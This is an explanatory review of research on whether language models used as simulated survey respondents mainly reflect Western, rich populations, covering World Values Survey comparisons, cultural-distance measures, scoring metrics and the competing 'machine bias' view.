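# Sources of bias in LLM-based agents, and whether simulated human preferences reflect mainly Western populations

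## What WEIRD means and how a model comes to state a preference

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers and companies also use LLMs as stand-ins for people, called simulated respondents. They give a model a description of a person and a survey question, then record its reply in place of a human's. Many studies find that the answers of simulated respondents are closest to those of people in rich Western countries. Others dispute this, and part of the disagreement is about how to measure resemblance.

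Pollsters and political scientists use simulated respondents to estimate public opinion, or to try out a questionnaire before giving it to people. Economists have them play experimental games. In the 11–20 money request game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one point less than the opponent. As Anthis, Liu and colleagues recount in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), people's requests vary widely, with a median of 17, while the LLMs in one test almost always asked for 19 or 20. In product research, companies show an advertisement to synthetic consumers before they pay for a human panel. Developers who want to test an AI agent, such as one that handles refunds, often have a second model, called a simulated user, play the customer.

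An LLM-based agent has a role or a goal and chooses actions as well as producing text, so a model that answers one survey question is hardly an agent. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the language model as the controller of a system with inputs from several sources, repeated rounds of interaction, a memory, and tools such as a search engine. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes agents for social simulation as having a profile of the simulated person, a memory, a planning step and an action. When Gan and colleagues sorted the literature by the part of the agent each study had examined, they found work on bias in the model itself and in systems that handle images as well as text, but none on bias in memory, tool use or repeated interaction. Most measurements of whose preferences a model expresses still come from single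 questions to a single model.

### The WEIRD critique of psychology

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used the label for the people behavioural scientists had mostly studied. They cited a count of subjects in the leading journals of six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Of those subjects, 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. The American samples were also narrow. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of them consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

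Henrich and colleagues reviewed the comparative studies they could find and concluded that psychologists could not assume that people everywhere are much alike, or that a narrow sample lies near the middle of the human range. A narrow sample would do little harm if either assumption held.

Their simplest case is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s a team of anthropologists and psychologists measured the strength of the illusion in 16 societies by lengthening one line until the viewer judged the two to be equal. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer, while the difference for San foragers of the Kalahari was indistinguishable from zero. The team attributed this gap to eyes adapting during childhood to the square corners of built environments.

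The Ultimatum Game bears more closely on preferences. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and if the stranger refuses, both get nothing. Subjects in industrialised countries, most of them students, typically offer 40% to 50% and often reject offers below about 30%. Theorists had taken this as evidence of an evolved human sense of fairness. Researchers then ran the game and its variants in 23 small-scale societies. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and nobody refused them. In almost half of the societies, people also grew more willing to refuse as offers became too generous, which undergraduates do not do. In the Dictator Game, where the second player cannot refuse, American adults gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. Americans were near the high end of the range, but the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea made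 higher average offers in the Ultimatum Game.

Henrich and colleagues expected humans to share a great deal, and took no position on what causes the differences. They left personal values out of their review because psychologists already expected those to vary between societies. Most research on language models studies those values, so it extends the critique to a subject the original did not cover. The worry about sampling still applies, because a researcher who has only seen answers from one population cannot tell a universal human trait from a local one. With a language model, the researcher does not even know which population, if any, the answers came from.

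### From training text to a recorded answer

What a study records as a model's preference is the result of several steps, starting with pretraining. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that comes next. The result is a base model, which responds to a survey question by continuing the text. Any opinion in the continuation is there because the training text made it likely. Anthis and colleagues caution that the training text records what people say on the internet, which can differ from what they do.

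The next step is instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the base model on example prompts with suitable answers, so that it answers a question instead of, for example, continuing with more questions. In preference tuning, people or other models then compare different answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Some developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. With either method, the raters are usually judging what makes a good assistant, rather than which answer a particular person, such as a farmer in Bangladesh, would give.

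Companies tend to release only the finished model, so outsiders can rarely inspect these stages separately. The open Tulu 3 series is an exception, since it starts from the base model Llama 3.1 70B and has a public version for each later stage. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) used the series to ask the model the same survey questions before and after each kind of training.

The researcher's part comes last. It begins with a persona prompt, which describes the person the model should answer as. Ziaei's personas are about 60 words long, and each is based on a real survey participant's data. One describes a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who is traditional in outlook, trusts strangers and is moderately active in his community. The prompt then gives a survey question and an instruction to "answer exactly as this person would" with a single whole number on the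 answer scale. All of Ziaei's prompts were in English, although many of the participants had answered the survey in other languages.

The last step is to obtain the model's answer, and how researchers do this affects how closely the model seems to match a population. A language model produces a probability for every possible reply. Ziaei mostly recorded the most probable reply. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, instead took the probabilities for all the options and averaged them over many personas. Researchers can also ask the model what share of a group would pick each option. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared this last method with asking for single answers, using questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. On a measure where 0 means that the simulated and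 human distributions are identical, the stated distributions scored between 0.011 and 0.023, and the single answers between 0.056 and 0.090.

### Where bias can enter, and what counts as bias

Bias can enter at four places along this chain. The training data may contain far more text by and about some populations than others. The training method may favour some views, or reduce varied views to one, whatever the data contained. During interaction, prompts, memory and exchanges with users or other agents may add bias by shaping what an agent does next. In evaluation, the choice of questions, answer format, simulated user or model judge (a model that grades another model's output) may make a system look closer to a population, or further from it, than it is.

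Bias here means a systematic difference between the simulated answers and those of the target population. Anthis and colleagues use nearly the same definition, and they distinguish it from the everyday sense of bias as prejudice. If English people hold a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of English respondents has to reproduce the mistake. A model that corrects it is a biased simulator, even if it is a fair-minded assistant. The other examples from Anthis and colleagues are about occupations. In 2024, 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives were men, so a model that makes half of its simulated executives women because it was trained to avoid gender stereotypes gets the population wrong. A model that makes most American pharmacists men also gets it wrong, because the stereotype is out of date and about 60% are women.

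Under this definition, a model that faithfully reproduces employers' prejudices is an unbiased simulator of employers, but nobody should use it to screen job applications. Whether an agent's difference from the population is a fault depends on what the agent is for.

### The World Values Survey, the cultural map and cultural distance

Most of the studies compare simulated answers with human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. Its interviewers give a representative sample in each a standard questionnaire on religion, family, work, politics, tolerance of minorities and equality between the sexes. Researchers often combine it with its sister survey, the European Values Study. According to the latter's *new dataset versions* notice, the joint data for 2017 to 2022 cover more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions. An eighth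 wave of the WVS started in January 2024 and is planned to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* entry. Most comparisons therefore use human answers that are several years older than the models.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed these answers into a chart, the cultural map. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritize individual freedom, tolerance and a say in public life. Sweden lies far to the right. Countries tend to move up and to the right as they grow richer and better educated. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement calls this shift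 "emancipatory moral progression", but one can use the coordinates without accepting that judgment.

A researcher can place a model on the map by having it answer the same questions. Abels and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to answer as a typical human being, and its answers placed it among the countries of Catholic Europe.

A point on a map is an average, however, and averages can hide a lot. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, give the example of Brazil and Turkey, which score 38 and 37 on a well-known index of individualism although Brazilians disagree with one another far more than Turks do. Their own measure, cultural distance, compares whole distributions of answers. They borrowed it from population genetics, where it expresses how far two populations differ in their genes,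 and put survey questions in the place of genes:

cultural distance = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

For a single question, H_T is the chance that two people from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is the same chance for two people from one country. If two thirds of country X and one third of country Y answer yes, and the countries are of equal size, two people from the combined population disagree half of the time and two people from the same country disagree four ninths of the time. The distance is then (1/2 − 4/9) / (1/2), or about 0.11. It would be 0 if the two countries had identical distributions of answers, and 1 if everyone in X said yes and everyone in Y said no. The overall figure combines many questions. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" because people in some countries are more likely than others to choose extreme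 answers. As a result, the measure detects opposed beliefs better than differences of degree.

In survey data from 2005 to 2014, Canada's cultural distance from the United States is 0.026, Great Britain's is 0.046, Japan's is 0.115 and Egypt's is 0.234, the largest of the 80 countries. More surprisingly, Singapore (0.038) is closer to the United States than Britain is, Zambia (0.083) is about as close as Germany (0.080), and Sweden (0.115) is as far away as Japan. Countries at similar distances from the United States may also have little in common. Sweden and Colombia (0.102), for example, are 0.261 apart. Distance from the United States is thus only a rough proxy for how WEIRD a country is, and a model whose answers fit Americans well may not fit Norwegians (0.124).

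### Three ways to score a simulation

Studies of simulated respondents mostly compare two sets of answers to the same question, one human and one simulated. Mean skew is the gap between the two averages. Spread retention, which Ziaei writes as σ_r, is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means the spreads match, and 0 means every simulated answer is the same. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average shift, in scale points, that would turn the simulated answers into the human ones. If both sets have the same number of answers, one can compute it by sorting each set from lowest to highest, pairing the answers in order and averaging the absolute differences.

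In a hypothetical population, half of the people answer 2 on a ten-point scale and half answer 8, so the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3. Three simulators each generate answers meant to reproduce this distribution.

| Simulator | Its answers | Mean skew | σ_r | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | half 1, half 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | of every 32 answers, nine are 1, fourteen are 5 and nine are 9 | 0 | 1 | about 1.9 |

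Simulator A has no mean skew, but it turns a country split into two camps into one of unanimous moderates, all giving an answer that no real person gave. Spread retention detects this error. Simulator B keeps the two camps and the full distance between them but puts both a point too low, which mean skew detects and spread retention cannot. The Wasserstein distance reflects both errors, and by this measure B is the better simulation. Because it is a single number, though, it does not show whether the average has moved or the disagreement has vanished.

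Simulator C passes both of the simpler tests but is still wrong, because it produces a large middle group that the human answers lack. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) handles such cases with a related measure, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the exact sum of three parts: the squared difference of the means, the squared difference of the standard deviations, and a remainder for the shape of the distribution. A's error comes entirely from the standard deviation (9), B's from the mean (1) and C's from the shape (4.5). In three of the study's data sets, shape made up a median of 29% to 33% of the distance between model and human answers, and in a fourth, with only four questions, almost 60%. Correcting the model's mean and standard deviation would not have removed that part.

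In practice, too, a model's average answer can move closer to the human average while its answers still vary too little. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) tested synthetic consumers in marketing studies and found that giving the models empirical evidence brought their average answers closer to the human average in every set-up. But for one model, 5.4-mini, spread retention rose only from 0.34 to 0.40 with one prompt format and from 0.35 to 0.49 with another. A company that checked only the averages would have missed how little its synthetic customers disagreed.

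In other cases the errors occur together. One WVS question asks, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. A version of Tulu 3 that Ziaei had trained further on WVS data answered 1 for every respondent in every country. The Kenyan average was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. For Kenya, σ_r is therefore 0 and the mean skew is 2.44. The Wasserstein distance is also 2.44, because no human answer can be below 1. The model is badly biased as a simulation of Kenyans, even though most readers will prefer its answer to the average Kenyan one.

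A σ_r below 1 does not by itself show that a model has caricatured a group, because people who share a persona still differ among themselves. Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser who knew only the persona, and always gave the average answer of people who fit it, would retain about 0.31 of the human spread. A distance above zero also needs a baseline, which *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) provides by splitting a human sample in half. On a scale that measures belief in a just world, the two halves were 0.05 apart by Wasserstein distance. Simulated answers were 0.19 from the human ones on average, but the distance ranged from 0.04 to 0.36 depending on how the researcher had set up the simulation. One team could therefore have reported a match as good as a second human sample, while another team using the same scale reported a failure.

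Researchers have drawn three views from scores like these. The first is that models mainly resemble Western populations. Atari and colleagues, for example, found that a model resembles a country's people less as the country's cultural distance from the United States grows. The second is that models resemble no population, because their errors vary from question to question and match no social group, a pattern that proponents of this view call machine bias. The third is that a model can stand in for many populations if it gets the right information about them, a view that goes back to Argyle and colleagues' simulated samples of American voters.

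## The case that language models resemble Western populations

People who think language models resemble Western populations claim that a model not told whose opinion to give tends to answer as someone in the United States, or a country like it, would. They also claim that when a model gets other populations wrong, it errs towards the American answer, and that the errors are larger for countries that are poorer or more culturally distant. Models don't have to match American answers exactly for this view to be right, but the lean towards them has to recur across surveys, tasks and models from different companies.

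### The 2023 study of "which humans"

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, objected to reports that called a model's performance "human-level" without specifying which humans. They took the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS) and put the same questions to one of OpenAI's models. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from the model, to roughly match the size of a country's sample. After cleaning, 262 variables remained. The paper calls the model only "GPT", but the literature review in *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies it as GPT-3.5.

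The researchers first ran a cluster analysis, which joins the most similar sets of answers step by step. GPT's answers grouped with those from the United States and Uruguay, and then with a group of answers from Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar to GPT's.

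Their best-known result is that the model's answers were less similar to those of people in countries culturally more distant from the United States (r = −0.70). To measure similarity, they correlated each country's average human answers across all the variables with the model's average answers. A high correlation means that the model's answers rise and fall from one question to the next much as that country's do. They then correlated these similarity scores with each country's cultural distance from the United States, a measure developed by Muthukrishna and colleagues and available for 49 of the nations. Squaring −0.70 gives 0.49, so about half of the variation between countries in their similarity to the model is associated with cultural distance.

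The correlation of −0.70 does not show how close the model is to Americans. Similarity could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 as cultural distance from the United States grows, or from 0.3 to 0.1, and either pattern could produce the same correlation. It also reflects only average answers, not their spread. The pattern is fairly robust, however. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme countries, was −0.72, and the relationship held when Atari and colleagues accounted for similarities between countries in the same region.

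They also found that GPT was an outlier in a principal components analysis, which condenses many variables into a few axes. GPT lay near the WEIRD countries on the first two axes, which capture 34.3% of the variation, but stood apart from the human populations on the third and fourth.

Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose countries are points along a straight road, with the United States at one end and the most distant country ten kilometres away. The model is level with the United States but five kilometres off the road. The United States is then the nearest country to the model, and the model's distance from the others grows along the road, to about eleven kilometres at the far end. But the model is still as far from the United States as the country halfway along the road is. A strong gradient therefore shows which population the model is closest to, but not whether it is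 close to any of them.

Atari and colleagues added two tasks that do not ask about values. In one, the triad task, people say which two of three things belong together. Given shampoo, hair and beard, some people pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, and others pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. WEIRD people pair things by category more often than most people do. The researchers gave GPT 20 such triads 1,100 times, and its answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all of the 31 human samples came from visitors to one research website, so they represent their countries less well than the WVS samples do.

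The self-concept task normally asks people to complete sentences that begin "I am". WEIRD people tend to list personal traits, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. GPT received a different prompt, which asked for ten ways an average person might identify themselves, and it mostly listed personal characteristics. Unlike the original task, this prompt tests how the model describes people in general. Most people are not WEIRD, so GPT's description fits a minority.

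### American, Western or rich

The similarity between GPT and a country's people correlated even more strongly with the country's development. The correlation was 0.85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, 0.85 with income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and 0.69 with the share of people using the internet. These figures may cover more countries than the 49 used for the −0.70 correlation, so the difference in size may not mean much. But they raise the possibility that GPT resembles rich populations, and resembles Americans partly because they are rich.

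Cultural distance and income lead to opposite predictions for some countries. Zambia, for example, is culturally closer to the United States than Sweden is. If only cultural distance mattered, a model should match Zambians better than Swedes, but if only income mattered, it should match Swedes better.

In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the explanations by scoring 64 countries and territories on each letter of WEIRD. Western was scored yes or no. The other four measures were average years of schooling, an index of industrial performance, national income per person and a rating of political rights. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 WVS questions on social values and measured the Wasserstein distance between its distribution of answers and each population's.

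Each of the five scores was individually associated with a closer match to the model when the prompt named no country. When Qi and colleagues put all five into one regression, only income and being Western remained statistically significant, while schooling, industry and democracy added nothing detectable. Income had the largest coefficient, −0.47, which means that a country one standard deviation richer was 0.47 standard deviations closer to the model. Being Western had a coefficient of −0.32 and was barely significant (p = 0.047).

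They also grouped the countries by how well the model matched them when the prompt named the country. One group held the English-speaking countries with parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and another held the main East Asian societies and Russia. The model matched these two groups about equally well, but it matched the remaining, mostly poorer countries less well. Studies that compare Americans with East Asians, as much of cross-cultural psychology does, therefore miss the populations that the model matched worst.

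Qi and colleagues' ranking of income above Westernness calls for caution because it comes from one model of the GPT-3.5 generation. They chose an old model on purpose, since newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more questions and put nearly all their probability on one option. Henrich has also argued against breaking the WEIRD label into its letters, because he meant it to raise awareness and not as a theory with five parts.

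### The cultural map and other early tests

Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, placed successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3 onwards, on the Inglehart-Welzel map by asking them the survey questions behind it. When the prompts named no country, the models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The map positions countries using ten survey indicators, which *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists as happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, and two short indices, one of political priorities and one of personal autonomy. Factor analysis turns these indicators into the map's two coordinates.

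A position based on ten answers can shift considerably if one answer changes, so *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeated the exercise with many wordings of the instructions.

Durmus and colleagues (2023) used a much broader set of questions. Their GlobalOpinionQA data set combines multiple-choice questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's international polls with the distribution of answers in each country. By default, the tested model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. The cluster analysis also placed a South American country, Uruguay, beside the United States.

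An early study of free text is often cited for the same conclusion but supports it less well. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 speak as men and women of different ages from eight countries, and scored its replies from traditional to secular. The scores accounted for about 80% of the variation between American age and sex groups, and for almost none in Nigeria, Vietnam or Japan. But the model's average error was smaller for Nigerians than for Americans, and its replies leaned traditional overall, which does not suggest a Western bias. The 80% figure also doesn't show the direction of the relationship. Across the sample, the model portrayed older people as more traditional, while in the human data they were slightly more secular.

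### Newer models

Most of this early evidence came from American models, so the Western lean might have been specific to American companies. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from American companies with ten from Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. It used a 36-item questionnaire on moral values and 19 WVS questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are ever justifiable. It standardised each person's and each model's ratings so that a habit of rating everything highly would not count as a difference in values.

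On both surveys, the models' answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. On the WVS questions, this gap was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, made only a slight difference.

A few questions account for much of the gap on the World Values Survey. Models and Americans were more accepting than Chinese participants of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits one is not entitled to. Removing this Western lean may have drawbacks. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) found in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* that the risk of discriminatory beliefs rises with cultural representation.

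The comparison has weaknesses. Haslett and colleagues excluded five of the 20 models from the main WVS analysis because those models refused to answer some questions. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answer was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants, so the measure itself is slightly biased towards Americans. All 20 models, however, were closer to Americans by a far larger margin. Because the study compared only two populations, it could not distinguish a bias towards Americans specifically from one towards rich or Western countries in general.

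*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared models with six countries, and its figures suggest that the models resemble Americans in particular. With no country in the prompt, GPT-5 had a total distance of 87 from Americans. Its distance from the French was 205, about the same as from Iranians (202) and more than from Indians (187). DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, was 52 from Americans, 153 from the French and 258 from the Chinese. If "Western" includes France, these two models were not especially Western. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings that GPT-3.5 was also close to the Dutch and the Germans, and six countries are too few to resolve the question.

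*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) separates a model's default judgements from its estimates for particular countries. It uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in ten situations. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings in each society, and then to rate the same scenarios with no society named.

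When no society was specified, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. Typicality does not explain the match with the United States, which came between 40th and 81st when Eriksson and colleagues ranked each model's 90 sets of estimates by how typical they were.

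However, when the models' default was compared with people's actual ratings, the United States was only the 4th to 24th closest society. The default therefore matched the models' estimates of American norms better than it matched American respondents. The human samples were not representative, since students made up 70% of respondents on average, but the students' average ratings were nearly identical to those of the full samples.

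The same study weakens the claim that models estimate norms most accurately in rich countries. Errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between development and error of −0.52 to −0.77, but those societies also had less unusual norms and clearer contrasts between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, which makes their ratings easier to estimate. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for this, most of the relationship disappeared, and in some models all of it did. GPT-5 recovered about 25% of the ways in which Western societies differ from the average society, the same as for African societies and less than the 38% for Asian ones.

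### Individualism in the advice models give

Many people ask AI assistants for advice, but they rarely ask them survey questions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten dilemmas. In one, a student wants to quit a degree that their parents chose and borrowed money to pay for. In another, a family presses for an arranged marriage. In a third, an eldest child is offered a job abroad while their ageing parents need support.

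The audit covered ten countries. For the United States, the models received each dilemma in English with nothing added. For the other nine, they received three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The models gave 840 replies in total. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced, and Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings.

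The main measure, misalignment, is this rating minus an "anchor" taken from the WVS, which is meant to give the country's own position on the same scale. Misalignment averaged +0.76, so the advice was on average more individualist than local values. GPT-5.4 scored +0.92, Claude +0.89 and Gemini +0.46. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at +1.85. Only Japan had a negative figure, −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training text.

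These figures are unreliable because most of the anchors measure something else. The audit gives the number of each World Values Survey question it used, and the survey's questionnaire shows what interviewers asked under that number.

| Question | What the audit takes it to measure | What the questionnaire asks | Dilemmas that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | religion | how important religion is in the respondent's life | 2 |
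| Q31 | obedience | whether men make better business executives than women | 2 |
| Q45 | attitudes to divorce | whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing | 2 |
| Q71 | deference to authority | confidence in the government | 3 |
| Q75 | gender roles | confidence in universities | 1 |

Only Q6 clearly fits its label. The problem seems to go beyond labelling, since Germans (2.35) come out as slightly less individualist than Indians (2.39) on the supposed divorce anchor, which is odd for a question about divorce.

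The scaling is also suspect. On Q45, Nigeria's anchor is exactly 1.00 and Japan's is exactly 5.00, which the audit describes as the two ends of the response scale. That would require every Nigerian respondent to have given one extreme answer and every Japanese respondent the other. More probably, the calculation stretched the scale to run from the lowest country to the highest. In that case, the anchors are not on the judges' scale, and subtracting them has no clear meaning.

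The judges' ratings do not depend on the anchors, and they differ much less between the two countries. Averaged over the three versions, advice for Nigeria scored 3.91 and advice for Japan 3.68, a difference of 0.23. The difference in misalignment is 2.28, so nearly all of it comes from the anchors. This leaves little evidence for the apparent reversal for Japan or for the ranking of dilemmas by how biased the advice was.

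The models' ratings still usually fell on the individualist side of the scale, although they shifted with the country in the direction most readers would expect. Plain English prompts for the United States had an average rating of 4.23. Prompts in the local language that named no country averaged between 3.90 and 4.17 for eight of the nine other countries, and 3.15 for prompts in Hindi. English prompts that named the country produced a wider range, from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany, with China, Japan and Mexico at 3.50.

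The lean appears in all three models. The anchors were the same for each model, so they cancel out when the models are compared with one another. Claude and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.03 points, and Gemini was more than 0.4 points less individualist than either. The published averages imply ratings of about 4.0 for GPT-5.4, 3.9 for Claude and 3.5 for Gemini. The effect of language was less consistent. When the prompt named the country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

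Even the raw ratings need a human comparison, which the audit lacks. It did not ask people in Lagos or Delhi what they would advise, and a rating of 3 means only that two language models rated the advice as balanced. In several dilemmas, the narrator also already wants the more individual option. One narrator has had severe anxiety for almost a year and has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist, but the family calls seeing one shameful. Advice to see the therapist might well be common in Nigeria too.

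The judges also knew which country each user was meant to be from, which could have influenced their ratings. The local-language prompts for Nigeria were in English, so those without a country name were identical to the American ones. The Nigerian prompts scored 4.17 and the American ones 4.23, which suggests that knowing the country made little difference to the judges, at least for that pair.

### What the view predicts

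The Western view and the machine-bias view both allow a model to be far from most populations, but they predict different patterns of error. If the Western view is right, a simulated Nigerian's answers should usually err in the American direction on questions where Nigerians and Americans disagree, whether the question is about religion, trust or divorce. Under machine bias, the direction of the error on one question doesn't help predict the direction on the next, and the population nearest to the model should change with the set of questions. The United States repeatedly ranks among the nearest populations in studies with different questions and models, which favours the Western view. Machine bias more easily explains why GPT falls outside the human range on two axes and why the United States ranks as low as 24th on everyday norms.

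If models can simulate many populations, a prompt with the right information should close the gap between their answers and those of real people. Some of that gap should remain if models mainly resemble Western populations, with their answers still leaning Western. Telling a model to answer as an American should also change little, because it already does so. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, this instruction reduced GPT-5's distance from real Americans only from 87 to 83, but it increased DeepSeek-V3.1's from 52 to 98.

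A third explanation for an apparent American lean is that the model always answers near the middle of the scale. Such a model will be closest to populations with moderate averages, which on many questions may include Americans. The most informative questions are therefore those on which Americans are at one end of the human range, because a middle answer is then far from the American one.

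## The case that models resemble no population and that the tests mislead

Some researchers doubt that a language model resembles any population closely enough for the comparison to be useful. First, they argue that models show machine bias, meaning that the direction of their errors changes from topic to topic and matches no social group. Second, they argue that a model's answers depend partly on the order of the options, the labels on the scale and the wording of the instructions, so survey scores partly reflect the survey's design. But a badly designed survey can also produce errors that change direction, so evidence for the second claim can weaken the first.

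### Machine bias

Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, compared models' answers to survey questions with people's. The models' answers to each question varied little and were strongly biased, and the direction of the bias changed at random from topic to topic. The preprint presents this as a third option beside "representativity", the idea that models can stand in for the people they simulate, and "social bias", the idea that their answers reflect the views of particular groups. The models' answers to each question fell within a small region of "social space", and the region changed with each question. Such a model might answer a question about God as a secular Swede would, and the next question, about trusting strangers, as a Colombian would.

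The team had the WEIRD debate in mind. One of its members, Étienne Ollion, gave a talk called *Biais Humain, Biais Machine* (2024), with a subtitle about whether generative models are WEIRD.

Wang's (2026) literature review in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* describes a comparison that covered five countries and four questions from the World Values Survey. Wang also reports that the models gave nearly the same distribution of answers whichever social group the prompt named.

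Four questions are too few to show that errors are random. If a model leans towards the Western answer on 70% of all questions, four questions picked at random would all show that lean only about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The rest of the time, a researcher would see errors in different directions and might conclude that there was no pattern.

Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, used more questions. They had six models answer 15 WVS questions on economic views and wellbeing as people of various ages, classes and education levels in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. The model's average differed significantly from the human average in 85 of 90 comparisons. With samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so their second test is more informative. They drew random groups of real respondents and checked whether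 the group's average or the synthetic average was closer to that of the whole population. A single respondent was closer than the synthetic average 47.5% of the time, the average of two respondents was closer 60.8% of the time, and the average of 16 was closer more than 86% of the time.

By this measure, the synthetic data were worth about as much as one randomly chosen respondent. Several questions were an unfair test of the models, however, because they asked whether the respondent's household had gone without food, medicine or cash, which is a fact about a family and not a preference. Ivetta and colleagues call the models' biases unpredictable, but they did not check whether the errors tended towards the American answer, so their results are as consistent with a Western lean as with machine bias.

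Evidence from newer models supports one part of the machine-bias claim and contradicts another. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, each based on the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 15 attitude questions and compared each answer with the real participant's.

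Among the real participants, the profile explained 19% of the variation in answers. In the simulated answers, it produced variation equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models exaggerated the importance of the profile, so simulated people with different profiles differed too much and those with the same profile hardly differed. Repeated runs added only 12% of the variation that real people with the same profile show.

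The profile also accounted for about 70% of the variation in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Together, these figures imply that Gemini's total variance was about 89% of the human total and GPT-5-mini's about 64%. A researcher who checked only the overall spread of Gemini's answers would have found little wrong, because exaggerated differences between groups made up for most of the missing disagreement within them.

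This also helps explain why models can do well on averages and badly on individuals. The simulated answers correlated with the typical answer for the profile at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini), but with the particular person's answers at 0.28 and 0.26. The real participants' own answers correlated with the typical answer at only 0.44. Suchecki and Florès also found that each model shifts all its answers by its own amount. As the machine-bias view holds, this shift is specific to the model and not to any social group, but it does not vary randomly from topic to topic.

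### Scales that models read backwards

An error can change direction between questions because the model misreads the scale. Wang had two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as respondents from 30 countries. For 39 of the questions, the prompt gave the scale only as digits, such as "0-10", with no labels for the ends. On some questions, the models then ranked the countries backwards.

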